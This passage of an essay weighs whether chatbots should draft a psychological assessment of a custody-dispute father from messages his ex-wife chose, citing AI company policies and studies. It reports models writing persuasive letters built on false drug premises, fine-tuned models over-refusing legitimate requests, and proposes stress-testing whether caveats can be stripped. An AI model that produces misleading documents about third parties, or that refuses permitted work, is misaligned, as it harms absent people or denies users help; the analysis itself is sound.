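The mother's selection of messages is still a problem, because twelve hostile messages in date order look like a pattern. The model should ask her for the whole conversation. If she can't or won't provide it, the model should put "12 messages chosen by the mother; the rest not supplied" at the top of the document.

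For this request, the best answer combines several of the five. The model declines to give an opinion about his personality, explains why in two sentences, writes the chronology, and tells her she can ask her lawyer whether the court could order a proper evaluation. This would stop a worried parent from misleading a court by accident, which is probably more common than deliberate lying, though it would not stop a determined liar.

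### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules require

OpenAI publishes one set of rules for users and another document on how its models should behave. The current version of its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a ban on tailored legal advice that covered any advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Many users thought that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, but it continued to answer them. The law firm Baker Donelson said that the tools would work as before and that OpenAI was essentially trying to limit its liability.

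The clause now covers "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice. A company that sold custody assessments written by ChatGPT would break it, but the mother, who is asking on her own behalf, apparently would not. The policies also forbid users from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

Another clause fits her request better. It prohibits using OpenAI's services to judge or categorise people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. Read literally, this covers the assessment, but it would also cover asking whether a date was being rude. The clause appears in a list with facial recognition databases and mentions social scoring, so OpenAI probably had large systems in mind.

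The policies also ban automating high-stakes steps without human review, including submissions in legal and medical matters. But the mother would presumably read the assessment before filing it, and that could count as human review because the clause doesn't require the reviewer to have any qualifications.

Users who break these rules can lose their accounts, but what ChatGPT writes depends more on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), two of these are honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care, which includes "following relevant social and professional norms". An update in August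 had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Professional norms would rule out diagnosing a man whom nobody had tried to examine, but the Spec also gives weight to the user's choices. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Spec's position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead, and quotes a passage criticising a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Letting the user go ahead is reasonable when the user would suffer from a mistake, but here the father would suffer, and perhaps the daughter.

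According to the same passage, the model should consider how a user might respond on learning of consequences she has overlooked. The mother may not realise that the father's lawyer could ask who examined him, and that the answer could damage her credibility on everything else, including the visits he did cancel. If the model tells her this, she may well prefer the chronology.

Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. The company wants Claude to be "genuinely helpful to the people it works with" and to society, while avoiding deception. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes honesty traits from it, including "calibrated", meaning that confidence should match the evidence. Under the constitution, creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing is a form of deception, and Claude should not deceive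 third parties on a user's behalf. Together, these two principles come close to a rule against borrowed authority. Even if every sentence in the assessment were hedged, its headings would give the judge a false impression of what somebody had done.

The same document does not count persuasive writing at a user's request as lying, so one could argue that Claude is only ghostwriting the mother's case. That argument works for a letter in her name, where the judge knows whose case it is, but an assessment hides that the case is hers. The constitution also cautions against refusals. An outside summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic as saying that excessive caution is just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. For subjects such as medical advice, Anthropic may give Claude supplementary guidelines.

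The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review legal or health advice before it reaches consumers. Like OpenAI's clause on licensed advice, this rule targets businesses that build products with the model, so it has little effect when a parent types into a chat window.

Written principles also don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, acknowledged that the company's models did "not yet fully reflect" it.

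### Letters about a drug that was the same drug

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models respond to requests that rest on a premise the models could recognise as false. Each model got 50 requests to write a persuasive letter warning people that either the brand-name or the generic version of a drug had new side effects and that they should take the other. The two versions are the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. Earlier tests had found that the models could match the names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to spot the problem.

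In one addition to the prompt, the researchers then told the model that it could refuse. In another, they told it to recall how the two names were related before answering.

| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | at least 66% |

Permission alone raised refusals to 64% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-4o but barely affected the Llama models. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also explained what was wrong with the request. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, mostly refused without giving the right reason, which would be less useful to a patient who had mixed up two names.

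Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues trained the two smallest models on 300 requests paired with good refusals. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. The effect extended to other kinds of equivalent names, such as writers' real names and their pseudonyms.

The trained models also refused some sensible requests. Of 20 valid requests, including some about real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 8B fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, because the models explained their refusals and did about as well as before on general tests. Twenty requests are too few for a precise rate, but pharmacists would soon stop using a tool that refused a quarter or more of their legitimate requests.

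The custody request differs from these because a model can identify two names for the same drug but can't determine whether Mr D. has a personality disorder. It can still detect that the conversation contains no examination, although the title "Psychological Assessment" implies that there was one.

The recall prompt may be more practical for assessments than it was for drugs. Chen and colleagues warn that the method doesn't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact will expose each bad request. But the relevant facts are the same for every assessment. A company could instruct its model to establish, before writing any conclusion, who examined the person, which tests they used and who will sign the document.

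These models date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Chen and colleagues expected that models which reason before they answer might resist such requests better. No one appears to have published a test of whether current models will write a psychological assessment of a third party from a handful of messages. Researchers could test this inexpensively by sending the same twelve messages with a request from a parent, then from a psychologist who includes interview notes, and recording whether the model reaches a diagnosis. They should also ask the model to shorten the document and drop the caveats, because limits that a user can remove with one request don't protect the person being assessed.

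### Fewer disclaimers each year

Chatbots have largely stopped giving disclaimers, the mildest of the five responses. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested several generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the text questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

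The study counted phrases, so it could miss the same caution expressed in different words. For example, "I'd want an X-ray before ruling out a fracture" is more useful than a stock disclaimer but might not count as one. Still, the drop in disclaimers is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Companies have reasons to cut disclaimers. Users find them tedious and soon stop paying attention to a warning attached to every answer. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, from March 2026, list fewer unnecessary "caveats" among the improvements. This may be compatible with the later section of the Spec on capabilities and limits. A model can reasonably drop the tenth reminder to the mother that she is talking to an AI and still write "Examination: none" in a document for a judge, who needs that information.

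The decline in disclaimers probably matters less for third parties than one might expect from the figures, because a disclaimer in the chat rarely reached them. It matters more for someone who asks about himself, as Soelberg did when he requested his "clinical cognitive profile".

### The case for restraint, and the case against

The father never sees the chat. He can't correct the model when it describes his work schedule as "inconsistent engagement", and he may first learn of the assessment when it affects whether he sees his daughter. The mother can accept the risk of using a chatbot on her own behalf, but not on his. The woman in the Jane Doe lawsuit, whose former boyfriend allegedly sent reports about her to her clients, was in the same position. Many arguments for giving users what they ask for assume that the user bears the consequences, but in these cases someone else does.

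The first objection is that professionals need drafts. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who has a model draft a referral letter for knee pain, corrects it, adds her own question for the specialist and signs it. A model that refused to write anything in clinical form would waste her time. The paper also describes a resident who skims a discharge summary and signs it without noticing that it lists a discontinued drug as current. Both have the same tool and licence, so a rule based only on who is asking would treat them alike.

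A company could offer clinical drafting through separate products for professionals. OpenAI has partly done this. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that on 24 November the company released healthcare versions of its models that can search a medical index and cite what they find. It says they don't replace professional judgement. But any organisation with access to OpenAI's developer platform can use them without a special healthcare workspace, so they aren't limited to licensed professionals.

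Leaving blanks avoids much of this difficulty because the model doesn't have to verify anyone. The psychologist loses perhaps a few minutes filling in an opinion she should be writing herself. The mother gets a form she can't honestly complete. Novelists and teachers who want an invented case can still have one, with a made-up patient and "fictional" in the title.

Another objection is that a refusal only sends people elsewhere. Moëll and Sand Aronsson argue that prohibition risks "driving usage underground", away from any safeguards. They offer this as a reason for harm reduction, the approach behind needle exchanges, but don't measure how often it happens. Chen and colleagues' results show that someone whom Llama 3 70B refused could have taken the same request to GPT-4 and got the letter every time. People can also run open models on their own computers, where company policies have little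 effect.

The risk that users will turn to another chatbot is a good reason to avoid bare refusals, but a weak reason not to offer the chronology instead. A parent who receives something she can use at the hearing has less reason to try another chatbot. If she does, she will at least have read why nobody can diagnose a man from his text messages. Some people will still get the assessment elsewhere, but the first company isn't obliged to write a misleading document just because a competitor would.

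Restraint can also hurt the person who asks. A parent who is frightened of her former husband may have no lawyer and may write badly under stress. If a model keeps steering her towards neutral wording, it could make real danger look like a scheduling dispute. The model should therefore be cautious about diagnosis but help freely with everything else. It can help her describe what he did, keep her own words for how it felt, and tell her how to seek urgent protection. A blanket rule against court documents would deny this help to her and to people who can't afford lawyers.

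### Accuracy without an examination

The objection that has gained the most support recently is that AI may be better than physicians at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

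After results like these, the fact that a diagnosis came from a chatbot is no longer a convincing reason to call it worthless. If a hospital's AI outperforms its doctors, a patient has good reason to want the AI's diagnosis, whatever the law says about who may sign it.

But MAI-DxO could request findings, such as blood test results, and receive them. The study therefore measured how well the system reasons when it can get evidence about the patient. The custody request offers no such evidence about the father. The model has no tests to order and can question only the mother, who can only provide more of her own side.

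A short calculation shows how little even a perfect reader could get from the messages. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of fathers in such disputes have the disorder. Suppose also that a former wife could find twelve hostile messages from 95% of the fathers who have it and 80% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, and the probability rises from 5% to about 6%. The wording of the messages might add something, but she picked them for their wording too.

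A more accurate model should be less likely to write "consistent with narcissistic personality disorder", because the messages barely change the probability that the person has it. Confidently filling in the diagnosis heading is evidence that a model is inaccurate on this task, even if it does well on hospital cases.

If researchers validated a better future model on the complete message histories of thousands of people, its output would be real evidence with a known error rate. That error rate would still not apply to twelve messages selected by an opponent, unless the researchers had tested the model on selections like that.

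If nobody met the father, a psychological assessment of him misleads the judge even if the diagnosis happens to be right, because the judge will infer from its form that someone met him, heard his explanation and will answer questions about the opinion. The father also loses his chance to explain the message about Saturday, and a court should want to hear his explanation whether or not it changes the outcome.

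Examining someone also doesn't guarantee an accurate conclusion. The physicians in Microsoft's study could ask the same questions and order the same tests, but still got nearly two thirds of the hardest cases wrong. A signed report from a psychologist who spent three hours with the father may also be wrong, so courts might do well to use a validated model alongside her. She could interview both parents, give the model every message between them, and report its result and error rate next to her own opinion. The father's lawyer could then ask her to explain any difference between the two.
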